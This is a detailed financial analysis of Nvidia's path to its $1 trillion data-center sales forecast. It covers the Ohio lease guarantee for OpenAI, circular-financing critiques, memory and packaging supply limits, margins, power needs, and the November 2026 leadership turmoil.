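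2. If OpenAI is insolvent, or if SB Energy intends to end the lease over unpaid bills, Nvidia has a set period to check the claim, during which it covers certain costs.
3. Nvidia then chooses what to do with the building. It can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer, let the lease end, or postpone the decision for up to a year while it keeps paying.
4. Unless Nvidia takes over the lease, it pays SB Energy's remaining loss, up to a limit that falls over the 20 years.

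SB Energy must first use the tenant's security deposit to cover unpaid bills, and must also seek payment from the tenant's parent company and any insurance. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but might be able to pay little if it went bankrupt.

If OpenAI failed after three of the nine phases had opened, and the phases are equal in size, Nvidia's guarantee would be capped at about $35 billion, less any reductions by then. Nvidia redacted the loss formula from the public contract, but a guarantee of this kind usually covers the gap between an agreed minimum value and what the property brings in. If the minimum was $35 billion and SB Energy sold the buildings for $20 billion, Nvidia would pay about $15 billion. It could avoid that lump sum by taking over the lease, but it would then have to pay the rent and find a use for the buildings.

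Nvidia bears little of the construction risk. Each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease begins, and Nvidia owes nothing for SB Energy's loss unless the building meets the agreed conditions for use. Each guarantee also ends early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating. Nvidia has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts under similar arrangements.

At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, the first set of systems would bring in $110 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the maximum guarantee. This looks like a good deal for Nvidia, but OpenAI is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak. Nvidia would then be looking for new tenants while its other customers were cutting their orders.

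### How fast the exposure grew

In January 2026, Nvidia's maximum exposure from guarantees was $3.5 billion, all for neoclouds' leases. The Ohio deal raised it to $108.5 billion in August. By the end of October it was $118 billion, including $105 billion for Ohio, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The other guarantees had therefore grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter.

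Nvidia had paid nothing on these guarantees. That is weak evidence that they were safe, since almost nine-tenths of the total was for buildings that had not opened. Neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow to cover part of the original $3.5 billion.

In November, Kress said that Nvidia would have to pay only if partners defaulted and the other conditions for payment were met. She also said Nvidia would be selective about further financing, International Business Times reported. In its filing, Nvidia says it focuses such deals on "exceptional sites" and requires visible customer demand and long-term use. These standards are sensible, but Nvidia itself decides whether a project meets them.

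Larger totals have appeared in the press. In August, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) counted $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and equity. In November, Shilov (2026) put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. These totals combine very different risks. Nearly half of Tunguz's figure was money promised to suppliers, which helps Nvidia build systems but does not help customers pay for them.

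### The charge of circular financing

Critics argue that Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which signs a five-year contract to rent computing for $10 billion a year. A cloud company borrows against the contract and builds a $30 billion data center, including $20 billion of Nvidia systems. Nvidia books $20 billion of revenue, although the developer has enough money for only the first year of rent.

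The higher sales then make AI look more valuable. New investors pay more for the developer's shares, Nvidia records a gain on its stake, and both companies can raise money more easily for the next round. Even if every transaction is real and correctly reported, the sales would still depend on investors' confidence, because the developer's own customers do not yet pay enough to support them.

In a slump, the same links would increase Nvidia's losses. Its sales would fall while its investments lost value, and it might have to pay for empty buildings and unwanted neocloud capacity.

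The critics' best evidence is the Ohio contract, which states that SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee. Sales of Nvidia systems for that site therefore depend directly on Nvidia's support, at least on the terms OpenAI received.

The obvious precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new phone and internet companies the money to buy their equipment. The makers booked the sales immediately and expected repayment later. When investors stopped funding the new companies around 2000 and 2001, many went bankrupt, including Lucent's customer Winstar. The equipment makers lost the money they had lent and the companies' future orders.

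Nvidia's position resembles theirs in that it supports young companies that rely on outside funding, and it books sales long before those companies have shown that they can pay. But telecom companies had laid far more fiber than they had traffic for, whereas in 2026 cloud providers had no idle Nvidia machines to rent out. Nvidia also has much more money to absorb losses. It had $57 billion in cash and debt securities in July and generated $70 billion of free cash flow in the first half of the fiscal year. Even the full Ohio guarantee would cost less than a year's free cash flow at that rate, though a slump bad enough to ruin OpenAI would also reduce that cash flow.

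On the August earnings call, Kress acknowledged that some people would call Nvidia's support circular financing but said, "We see it differently," Gerut reported. She argued that the leading developers have proven technology and fast-growing use, and that only a shortage of computing power limits their growth. She expected them to become the largest technology companies in history.

Kress makes a good case that demand for AI is real, but a less convincing one that the developers can pay, since a company can have more users than it can serve and still lose money on them. Anthropic's revenue supports Kress's argument much better than its number of users does, because the money comes from outside the circle of investors and suppliers.

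### How much of the forecast depends on Nvidia's support

Nvidia spent $42 billion on shares in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027, when its data center revenue was $164 billion. Even if all of that money had returned to Nvidia as orders, it would account for only about a quarter of that revenue. The actual share could be smaller, because the companies also spend money on staff, electricity and rival chips, or larger, because companies that also borrow can make several dollars of purchases for each dollar invested.

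Another way to estimate the share is to count sales to the companies that Nvidia supports. Nvidia estimates that the leading AI developers will provide about 15% of its data center revenue in fiscal 2027, and that the developers it supports will provide about a quarter of its business the following year. If sales are $350 billion in 2026 and $456 billion in 2027, those shares come to about $167 billion. Adding the full $36 billion promised to neoclouds, on the assumption that each dollar produces a dollar of sales, brings the total to about $200 billion, a fifth of the $1 trillion.

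The estimate leaves out neoclouds in which Nvidia only holds shares, so it is not a strict maximum. But it counts every purchase by a supported developer, including those the developer could have paid for from its own revenue. It counts no supported sales in 2025, when Nvidia's private investments were still small ($3.8 billion in July).

While systems are scarce, Nvidia could also send racks meant for a customer it supports financially to another buyer. Huang said in August that demand was well above what Nvidia could supply. If so, Nvidia's financial support in 2026 affected who received the machines more than how many it sold.

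This protection lasts only as long as unsupported buyers alone want everything Nvidia can make. If supported companies made up a fifth of sales, for example, and excess demand were smaller than that, some racks would go unsold without them. Nvidia has not published figures that would show whether unsupported demand is large enough, and the answer could change quickly as supply grows.

### The Bank of England's warning and the value of used chips

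In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. It also said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

The complaint that the financing is opaque is fair. Nvidia doesn't say how its $99 billion of investments is divided among companies, and the public version of the Ohio contract leaves out the formula for the largest possible payment under it. A lender to one neocloud would find it hard to judge how much that neocloud depends on OpenAI, or how many other lenders have taken the same risk.

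Stress could spread through the price of used GPUs. If a large neocloud failed, its lenders would seize its machines and try to sell them. Selling so many used GPUs at once would lower the value of the collateral behind every other neocloud's loans.

The value of that collateral depends on how long the chips stay useful, which investors dispute. Cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that this was too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. The choice of period has a large effect on reported profits. A company that buys $30 billion of GPUs records a cost of $5 billion a year over six years, or $10 billion a year over three.

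Lenders need to know whether the GPUs will lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year. If a used GPU is worth only as much as new hardware with the same performance, it loses about a third of its value every year. The table applies this loss to $100 of GPUs and a $70 loan that the borrower repays in equal yearly amounts.

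| Years after purchase | Value of the GPUs | Debt left on a five-year loan | Debt left on a six-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $67 | $56 | $58 |
| 2 | $45 | $42 | $47 |
| 3 | $30 | $28 | $35 |
| 4 | $20 | $14 | $23 |

The GPUs' value covers the debt left on the five-year loan throughout, though only just in the second and third years. It is less than the debt left on the six-year loan after two, three and four years. The calculation ignores the extra electricity that older chips use to do the same work, which would lower their value further.

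Actual prices in 2026 were much better for lenders. Rents rose for Hopper GPUs and even for six-year-old Ampere GPUs, which refutes the idea that GPUs become useless after two or three years. But those prices reflect a shortage, and a lender is most likely to need to sell the collateral after the shortage ends.

Nvidia may take on some of this risk too. Under its planned financing platforms, it could offer limited "residual-value support" for part of a project, covering some of the loss if the assets were worth less than expected when the financing ended. If it did this for GPUs, each new generation that increased its sales would also lower the value of the older GPUs it had guaranteed.

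## Supply of chips, memory, packaging and power

In August 2026 Nvidia's customers were planning purchases that would have doubled its revenue the following year, but Kress forecast growth of only about 70% because Nvidia could not get enough supply. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of January 2028, past the end of the period covered by the $1 trillion forecast.

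### From wafer to working rack

TSMC makes chips for Vera Rubin racks on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a chip. The most advanced wafers usually spend three months or more in the factory. TSMC uses its 3- and 5-nanometer processes for Vera Rubin systems, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure* (2026), a copy of a company announcement from November.

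SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory by stacking about a dozen thin memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires. One faulty layer can ruin a stack, so output depends on the share of stacks that work, called the yield, as well as the number of factories. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so a rack with 72 GPUs contains 576 stacks, or nearly 7,000 memory chips. The Vera processors also need memory, of a type used in phones and thin laptops.

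Advanced packaging joins the GPU chips and memory stacks into one module. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring and mounts that layer on a substrate, a small and precise circuit board. A mistake at this stage can waste two large GPU chips and eight good memory stacks. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics supply substrates, and Amkor and SPIL do some of the packaging.

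Foxconn (Hon Hai) and other manufacturers then build the modules into racks with switches, power equipment and liquid cooling. Installation has become faster. Hyperscalers took about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half as long as Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

A rack that lacks one component can't ship, so the scarcest part limits sales while the other parts pile up. Nvidia's inventory rose from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion in the July quarter as the company prepared to launch Vera Rubin.

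Nvidia did not disclose how many racks it shipped in the October quarter or their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Kress's figures for the Ohio campus allow an estimate of both. A 4.25-gigawatt site with 1.5 million GPUs would hold about 21,000 racks, and at $40 billion per gigawatt, each rack would bring in about $8 million, including networking. Vera Rubin's first-quarter sales of nearly $20 billion would then come from about 2,400 racks.

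### Which stage limits output

On the August call, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the tightest constraints, and suggested buildings and power, memory, and wafers as candidates. Huang did not rank them, but said that "our entire supply chain is challenged" and that everyone in it was running flat out. He had given a similar answer in November 2025, but sounded less worried. When asked then about power, financing, memory and chip factories, he said planning could solve all of these constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift.

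Other evidence suggests that memory was the tightest constraint in 2026. Kress described memory prices as "extreme" and expected them to rise further in 2027. Memory also accounted for most of the increase in Nvidia's supply commitments in the July quarter. Nvidia reported that expensive memory had also slowed sales of consumer PCs, which use its graphics chips.

| Stage | Suppliers | Evidence of scarcity in 2026 |
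|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC | Nvidia expanded its commitments in November |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Prices rose faster than Nvidia expected |
| Substrates | Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | New agreements to add capacity at existing factories |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | Nvidia was adding capacity at Amkor and SPIL |
| Rack assembly | Foxconn and others | Little sign of a separate shortage |
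| Buildings and power | Developers and utilities | Customers had to secure sites two or three years ahead |

Some suppliers can add capacity faster than others. A substrate maker can add machines to an existing building, while a new memory factory typically takes years to build and equip. Huang expected higher yields and new capacity to increase supply gradually during 2027.

Nvidia reports its supply reservations in dollars, not in wafers, memory stacks or packages, so outsiders have to estimate its share of each supplier's capacity. Nvidia's prices give a rough idea of how many GPUs the forecast requires.

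The October 2025 forecast implied about $50,000 per Blackwell package, including networking. The Ohio figures imply $113,000 for Vera Rubin. If the price instead rose in line with SemiAnalysis' estimates of the cost of owning and running each system, it would be about $75,000. In one scenario, 2026 sales are $290 billion of Blackwell and $60 billion of Vera Rubin, and the remaining $456 billion of the forecast is all Vera Rubin, sold in 2027.

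| | Sales | GPU packages |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $350 billion | 6.3 million to 6.6 million |
| 2027, enough to reach $1 trillion | $456 billion | 4.0 million to 6.1 million |

By this estimate, Nvidia could reach $1 trillion without making more GPUs in 2027 than in 2026, because each one would sell for much more. Rubin packages are harder to make than Blackwell packages, so production would not necessarily get easier. But the shortage mainly limited how far Nvidia could exceed Huang's minimum. Nvidia's August outlook implied roughly $700 billion of total revenue in fiscal 2028, which would require about 6 million to 9 million packages.

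### The growth of supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments (its promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity) grew nearly eightfold in a year. The table compares them with Nvidia's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of making the products it sells.

| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue that quarter | Commitments as years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $15 billion | 0.8 |
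| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29 billion | 3.3 |

The first figure comes from a copy of Nvidia's filing on Boardroom Alpha, and Shilov reported the last figure. Nvidia is growing so fast that it will use up its commitments sooner than the last column suggests. Even so, it went from reserving less than a year's supply to reserving several years' supply.

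Most of the $160 billion increase in Nvidia's supply commitments in the July quarter was for memory. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026) attributed the commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the memory purchases at "up to" $160 billion, including an agreement with SK Hynix.

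The $160 billion figure is the entire net increase in Nvidia's purchase commitments, so it only approximates the memory contracts. Some of the increase may have been for other components. But Nvidia received some of the goods it had already committed to buy, so its new commitments must have exceeded $160 billion. Higher prices also raise the value of commitments without increasing the number of chips.

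Several wider totals appeared in the press:

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $145 billion | April 2026 | Supply commitments and inventory |
| $366 billion | July 2026 | Supply, cloud services, Nvidia's own data center leases, promised investments and capital expenditure |
| $530 billion | August 2026 | The $366 billion, plus $56 billion of neocloud agreements and leases for others, and $108.5 billion of guarantees |
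| $540 billion | November 2026 | Commitments "to suppliers and customers" |

Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) says its $145 billion total also includes prepayments, but the $119 billion of commitments and $26 billion of inventory already add up to that amount. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is misleading because only about a fifth of the $530 billion was guarantees. The article also says supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, but the net increase was $160 billion.

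The $540 billion total in November can't cover the same items as the earlier $530 billion. By October, supply commitments, leases and cloud services, and guarantees alone came to $610 billion, so the $540 billion must leave some of these out. The $390 billion is the relevant number for how many systems Nvidia can build.

### What the commitments secure

Of the $279 billion in commitments in July, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. Kress said the commitments were essential for producing Vera Rubin and gave Nvidia confidence in its growth.

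These commitments covered only part of what Nvidia would need. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, about $700 billion of revenue in fiscal 2028 would cost roughly $190 billion to produce. The $87 billion of commitments due that year was less than half of that, although Nvidia would also have parts bought earlier. In July it therefore still had a lot of supply to arrange, and the further $111 billion of commitments by October probably filled part of the gap.

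In November, Kress said Nvidia's supply agreements extended to the end of the decade, Kerravala reported. As of July, only $12 billion of the commitments fell after fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. Unless most of the commitments added after July were for those later years, Nvidia had secured little of the supply it would need for them.

The commitments may also have done more to secure quantities than to fix prices. If Nvidia had fixed the price of most of its memory for 2027, Kress would have had less reason to warn that memory costs would keep rising.

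### What Nvidia would lose if demand fell

If customers bought a quarter less than planned in fiscal 2028, Nvidia's revenue would be $525 billion instead of $700 billion, and it would lose about $127 billion of gross profit. It would also have about $22 billion of excess components, a quarter of the $87 billion in supply commitments due that year. If it recovered half of that by delaying or reselling parts, it would lose another $11 billion, less than a tenth of the lost gross profit.

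A long slump would be more serious. If Nvidia did not need half of the $390 billion and recovered half the value of the unneeded portion, it would lose almost $100 billion, more than its record operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter. By comparison, the export restrictions on the H20 cost it $4.5 billion in 2025.

How much Nvidia recovered would depend on how far production had gone. Nobody else can use a wafer that TSMC has printed with Nvidia's designs. A memory maker that has not yet started on an order could switch its factory to ordinary memory, and might let Nvidia out of part of its contract for a payment. Finished memory stacks would be harder to sell elsewhere, because other makers of AI chips would probably be cutting orders at the same time.

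The commitments' price terms also matter. If prices are fixed, Nvidia would have to pay boom prices even after the market fell. If they follow the market, the commitments would shrink in a slump, but Nvidia has less protection while memory is expensive.

### Memory prices and gross margin

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of the products. Nvidia reported 74.9% for the October quarter, excluding some acquisition costs. That was above its forecast of 73.5% to 74.5%, and Nvidia attributed this to a favorable mix of products on the November earnings call. It still expected 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, and 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028.

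If gross margin falls from 74.9% to 71.5%, the cost of each $100 of sales rises from $25.10 to $28.50, or by about 14%. On the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia forecast for the January quarter, that would reduce profit by $4.4 billion. If memory made up a third of Nvidia's costs and caused the whole increase, memory prices would have to rise about 41%, or 27% if memory made up half. Kress blamed memory prices for the lower margins, but launching a complicated new product can also raise costs temporarily.

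Nvidia has responded by raising its own prices from the quarter that begins in February 2027. Its guidance is consistent with passing the extra cost on to customers dollar for dollar. For example, a system that sold for $100 and cost $25.10 would sell for $103.40 and cost $28.50. Nvidia would still earn $74.90 on it, but the margin would fall from 74.9% to 72.4%, near the middle of the range for fiscal 2028. If memory prices keep rising, as Kress expected, Nvidia would need larger price increases to stay in that range.

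These price increases count toward the $1 trillion. An increase of 3.4% would account for about $15 billion of the $456 billion needed in 2027, without giving customers any more computing power. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked in August how much of the improved outlook came from higher prices, and Huang did not separate price from other causes in his answer.

Kress argued that the same demand that drove Nvidia's growth had made memory expensive. That explanation is fair, but higher memory prices also mean that memory makers are taking a larger share of what AI customers spend.

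The same increase could be worse for Nvidia's rivals, whose chips also use high-bandwidth memory. If an Nvidia GPU cost $7,500 to make and sold for $30,000, an extra $1,000 in memory costs would cut its margin from 75% to about 72%. The margin on a rival chip that cost the same to make but sold for $16,700 would fall from 55% to 49%. A rival with better memory contracts would lose less margin.

### From dollars to gigawatts

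On the August call, Kress said Nvidia could bring in revenue of about $18 billion per gigawatt of data center with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang repeated these figures, put ordinary servers at perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion, and said he expected the figure per gigawatt to keep rising after Vera Rubin.

At those rates, $1 trillion of sales would fill 40 gigawatts of data centers if it were all Blackwell and 25 gigawatts if it were all Vera Rubin. The likely mix gives a figure in between:

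| Sales | Revenue per gigawatt | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: $194 billion, counted as Blackwell | $25 billion | 7.8 gigawatts |
| 2026: $290 billion of Blackwell | $25 billion | 11.6 gigawatts |
| 2026: $60 billion of Vera Rubin | $40 billion | 1.5 gigawatts |
| 2027: $456 billion of Vera Rubin | $40 billion | 11.4 gigawatts |
| Total: $1 trillion | | 32 gigawatts |

At full power, the machines would draw roughly half the capacity of France's nuclear power stations. If they ran that way all year, they would use about 280 terawatt-hours of electricity.

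Huang's November 2025 estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell would reduce the total to 29 gigawatts. But the $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin assumes that the customer buys nearly everything from Nvidia, including the Groq-based processors that the forecast excludes. A customer that buys less from Nvidia needs more power for each dollar of the forecast, which could raise the total.

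Vera Rubin's higher revenue per gigawatt makes power less of a limit on Nvidia's sales. Ten gigawatts of new sites can hold $250 billion of Blackwell systems or $400 billion of Vera Rubin systems. In this example, reaching $1 trillion takes 11.4 gigawatts in 2027, down from 13.1 gigawatts in 2026. Even $650 billion of data center sales in 2027 would need only about 16 gigawatts.

### Buildings, power and waiting chips

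The clearest comparison with power actually being connected comes from neoclouds, which Kress expected to add 5 gigawatts in 2026. That is well over a third of the power that Nvidia's sales for that year require in the table, so hyperscalers and other buyers would have to connect about 8 gigawatts in the same year.

If all of them managed that again in 2027, they would have enough room for the chips Nvidia must sell to reach $1 trillion. But they cannot quickly add room for many more. Huang said that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Most of the large sites that will open in 2027 were therefore already in development when he made his forecast.

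In a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Nvidia still records revenue from chips that its customers keep in storage, so the shortage of buildings affects its results only later, if customers delay their next orders.

By late 2026, waiting times seem to have been short at the largest companies, since hyperscalers had Vera Rubin working within about a month. Nvidia also gives priority to customers whose sites are finished, which should keep racks out of warehouses. On the November earnings call, Kress said that rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen more than 60% since its launch. That suggests installed machines were busy, but it isn't evidence of how many machines had yet to be switched on.

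Nvidia's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much equipment sold outside the hyperscalers is not yet in use. Of the roughly $170 billion of such sales expected in fiscal 2027, new neocloud capacity would account for $125 billion and ordinary companies for about $15 billion. Some of the remaining $30 billion went to AI developers building their own data centers, and some to research centers. The rest could be equipment in transit or waiting for power, but it would be a small part of Nvidia's annual sales.

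### Did demand really exceed supply?

Huang said in August that demand growth was "much greater than 70%" and that supply was the limit. Nvidia benefits if investors believe this, because a shortage suggests that its sales are safe. But its suppliers' behavior supports the claim, since memory makers were charging much more and still getting multiyear contracts. Nvidia would hardly have accepted lower margins and promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars if it could have easily bought the same parts.

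In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, partly because its suppliers could provide more. This is further evidence that components were the main limit on sales. Kress added that the forecast took into account whether data centers would be ready, how strong demand was and whether customers could finance their purchases, so these were close enough to limiting sales for Nvidia to include them.

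The size of the excess demand is much less certain. If demand grows 100% and supply grows 70%, customers would want about 18% more than Nvidia can deliver, or 200 units for every 170. Gerut reported that 70% growth would bring in $690 billion to $700 billion, so the gap would be worth about $120 billion a year.

Customers may have exaggerated their needs by that much. A buyer that needs 100 racks and expects to receive only 85% of what it requests has a reason to ask for 118. If every customer did this, their forecasts would grow 100% even though their real needs had grown only 70%. Customers also risk little by asking for more, since their forecasts are often non-binding and their deposits small.

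Rental prices are better evidence of demand than customers' forecasts, which can be padded, because they reflect what customers actually pay to use existing GPUs. They show a real shortage of computing in late 2026, but not how large the shortage will be at the end of 2027. By then, memory makers and packaging companies will have added capacity based partly on the needs Nvidia has described to them. If deliveries become reliable, customers will have no reason to ask for extra racks, and their forecasts could fall just as supply catches up.

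## Sales since the forecast, and the outlook that followed

In each of the three quarters Nvidia has reported since Huang's forecast, total revenue grew 18% to 20% from the previous quarter. The table also includes the company's guidance for the quarter ending in January 2027.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Change from a year earlier | Data center revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
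| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% | $75.2 billion | 21% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | $89.0 billion | 18% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $107.6 billion | 21% |
| January 2027 (guidance) | $130 billion | 91% | About $121 billion (estimate) | 12% |

The last data center figure depends on data centers keeping their 93% share of revenue. If they do, data center revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $393 billion. Just before the March keynote, analysts had expected $337 billion.

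Nvidia also beat its own guidance. In May it forecast $91 billion in revenue for the July quarter, and it reported $96.2 billion (Nvidia, 2026), slightly above the highest analyst estimate at the time. Revenue for the October quarter was 7% above the $108 billion that Kress forecast in August.

The guidance for the January quarter is weaker than it looks because the quarter has 14 weeks. At the same weekly rate, 13 weeks of sales would total $120.7 billion, only 4% more than in the October quarter. If Nvidia beat its guidance by 7% again, the increase on a 13-week basis would be about 12%, well below recent growth.

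Vera Rubin sales came to almost $20 billion in the October quarter, the first in which Nvidia shipped production systems. According to AlphaSense, management called it Nvidia's fastest product launch yet. Vera Rubin accounted for about 18% of data center revenue and more than all of the quarter's growth. Excluding Vera Rubin and the Hopper chips sold to China, data center revenue fell from about $88 billion in July to $85 billion in October. Either customers had begun to replace Blackwell orders with Vera Rubin orders, or Nvidia had begun to shift scarce components from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. Either change hardly affects the $1 trillion forecast, which counts both generations.

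### The first year-ahead outlook

On 26 August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year from February 2027 to January 2028. Huang said on the call that the company had "never guided to a year in advance" and that he wanted all investors to have the same information.

The outlook is easier to check than the $1 trillion forecast because it covers everything Nvidia sells. Readers can compare it directly with annual results, without working out which products count. But it is looser than quarterly guidance, because Nvidia called it preliminary and gave no margin of error.

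Analysts had expected growth of 44%, to about $570 billion. Gerut reported that Nvidia's outlook implied $690 billion to $700 billion. The analysts' figures imply about $396 billion for fiscal 2027, while Nvidia's imply about $409 billion. This higher starting point explains roughly $19 billion of the gap, and faster growth explains the other $106 billion.

Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha said the outlook "blew away expectations". In May she had thought growth would probably slow to about 36%, and three months later Nvidia forecast nearly twice that rate.

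The shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading, a modest gain for an outlook 22% above the consensus. In March, too, good news about the next two years had moved the price very little. Investors were also reacting to Nvidia's July-quarter revenue, which beat expectations at $96.2 billion against a forecast of $92.2 billion, but Nvidia had also just disclosed the Ohio guarantee. Gerut described Nvidia's support for other AI companies as a drag on the share price.

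Nvidia's guidance for the October quarter probably added little to the rise. It was at the top of the $105 billion to $108 billion range that large investors privately expected. Such private expectations are often higher than analysts' published estimates.

### The change of chief executive

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. According to Kerravala, the board said the reason was personal behavior that conflicted with Nvidia's code of conduct. Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. On 17 November, Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang.

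The board reversed itself within a week. It voted unanimously on 22 November to restore Huang as president, chief executive and director, and Nvidia announced the decision the next day. The company said the directors were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead, and that input from senior US officials had made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that President Trump said his own intervention had been "very important".

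Kress was interim chief executive for less than two weeks, but in that time Nvidia reported its November results and issued a new outlook for fiscal 2028.

### The increase to 75%

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress raised the 70% outlook to about 75%. Some investors had expected Nvidia to withdraw it after Huang left. In the October results, revenue was $6.7 billion above the consensus of $109.1 billion, and guidance for the next quarter was about $5 billion above consensus.

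The five-percentage-point rise in the growth rate is only part of the increase, because Nvidia also expects more revenue in fiscal 2027. Revenue for the first three quarters and the guidance for the quarter ending in January add up to $424 billion. Growth of 75% would bring the following year's revenue to $741 billion, about $46 billion more than the August outlook implied. The higher starting point accounts for $25 billion of that and the higher growth rate for $21 billion.

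Fiscal 2028 is also a week shorter than fiscal 2027, so revenue per week would have to rise about 78%. If revenue grew at a constant rate from the January guidance, adjusted for the extra week, it would have to grow 18% every quarter:

| Quarter ending | Revenue needed for 75% growth |
|---|---|
| April 2027 | $142 billion |
| July 2027 | $168 billion |
| October 2027 | $198 billion |
| January 2028 | $233 billion |

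Nvidia has grown that fast in each of the last three quarters, but from a much smaller base. Revenue in the final quarter in the table is twice that of the October 2026 quarter. On this path, Nvidia's quarterly revenue would rise by $35 billion in that final quarter, more than it rose in the six months to October 2026.

Kress supported the outlook partly with figures on how much people use AI. According to AlphaSense, the weekly number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months and 35-fold in a year. Agents accounted for about 80% of the tokens. Token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Even if the whole fall had come in those three months, spending at those prices would still have risen about 40%. But OpenRouter's traffic is a poor guide to how many systems a cloud company will order, because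 its customers can easily switch to whichever model is newest or cheapest, and its traffic has grown far faster than the tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for the world as a whole.

Nvidia's share buyback plans also depend on strong results. The company had $227 billion of approved buybacks left at the end of October, and management plans to complete them by the end of fiscal 2028. That would take about $45 billion a quarter, twice the $22 billion it spent in the October quarter.

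### How investors reacted in November

Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, reported that the shares rose more than 2% shortly after the results were announced, having fallen more than 36% over the previous month. Wheatley, writing later that evening, put the gain at more than 4%.

Huang's return had a much larger effect. On 23 November the shares rose 31.5%, their biggest one-day gain since May 2003, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5%. A 31.5% gain only partly reverses a 36% fall, since a $100 share that dropped to $64 would recover to about $84.

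These swings are poor evidence of what investors thought of the $1 trillion forecast. In March, the profits that analysts expected through the end of 2027 were worth only about 9% of the share price. That percentage was probably higher in November, since profits had risen and the shares had fallen, but it was still too small to explain a one-day rise of nearly a third. Investors must have been thinking mainly about later years, or about the risk of owning a company in turmoil.

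### What the episode means for deliveries through 2027

Analysts who commented on the resignation mostly separated the next year or two from the longer term. Kerravala thought Nvidia had made a convincing case that it could carry out its existing plans without Huang, but had not shown who would set its direction after that. He pointed out that the October quarter had ended before Huang left, so its results could not show how the company would manage without him; the higher outlook was better evidence.

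Most of what Nvidia will deliver in 2027 had also been settled before November. Vera Rubin was in production, and Nvidia planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. It had $390 billion of supply commitments, and customers had been preparing their sites for years. Kress said customers and suppliers were "100% behind us", and that TSMC's leaders had visited Nvidia's offices that week. As interim chief executive, she had good reason to say this, but much less reason to raise a forecast that she would soon have to defend.

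Now that Huang is back, whether Nvidia could deliver without him may no longer matter before the end of 2027. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers concluded that Huang was "too big to be fired". James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management warned that investors still had questions about whether spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, even with Huang back. St. Aubin's concern matters more for Nvidia's 2027 sales, because customers that cannot earn enough from their machines will stop buying them whoever runs Nvidia.

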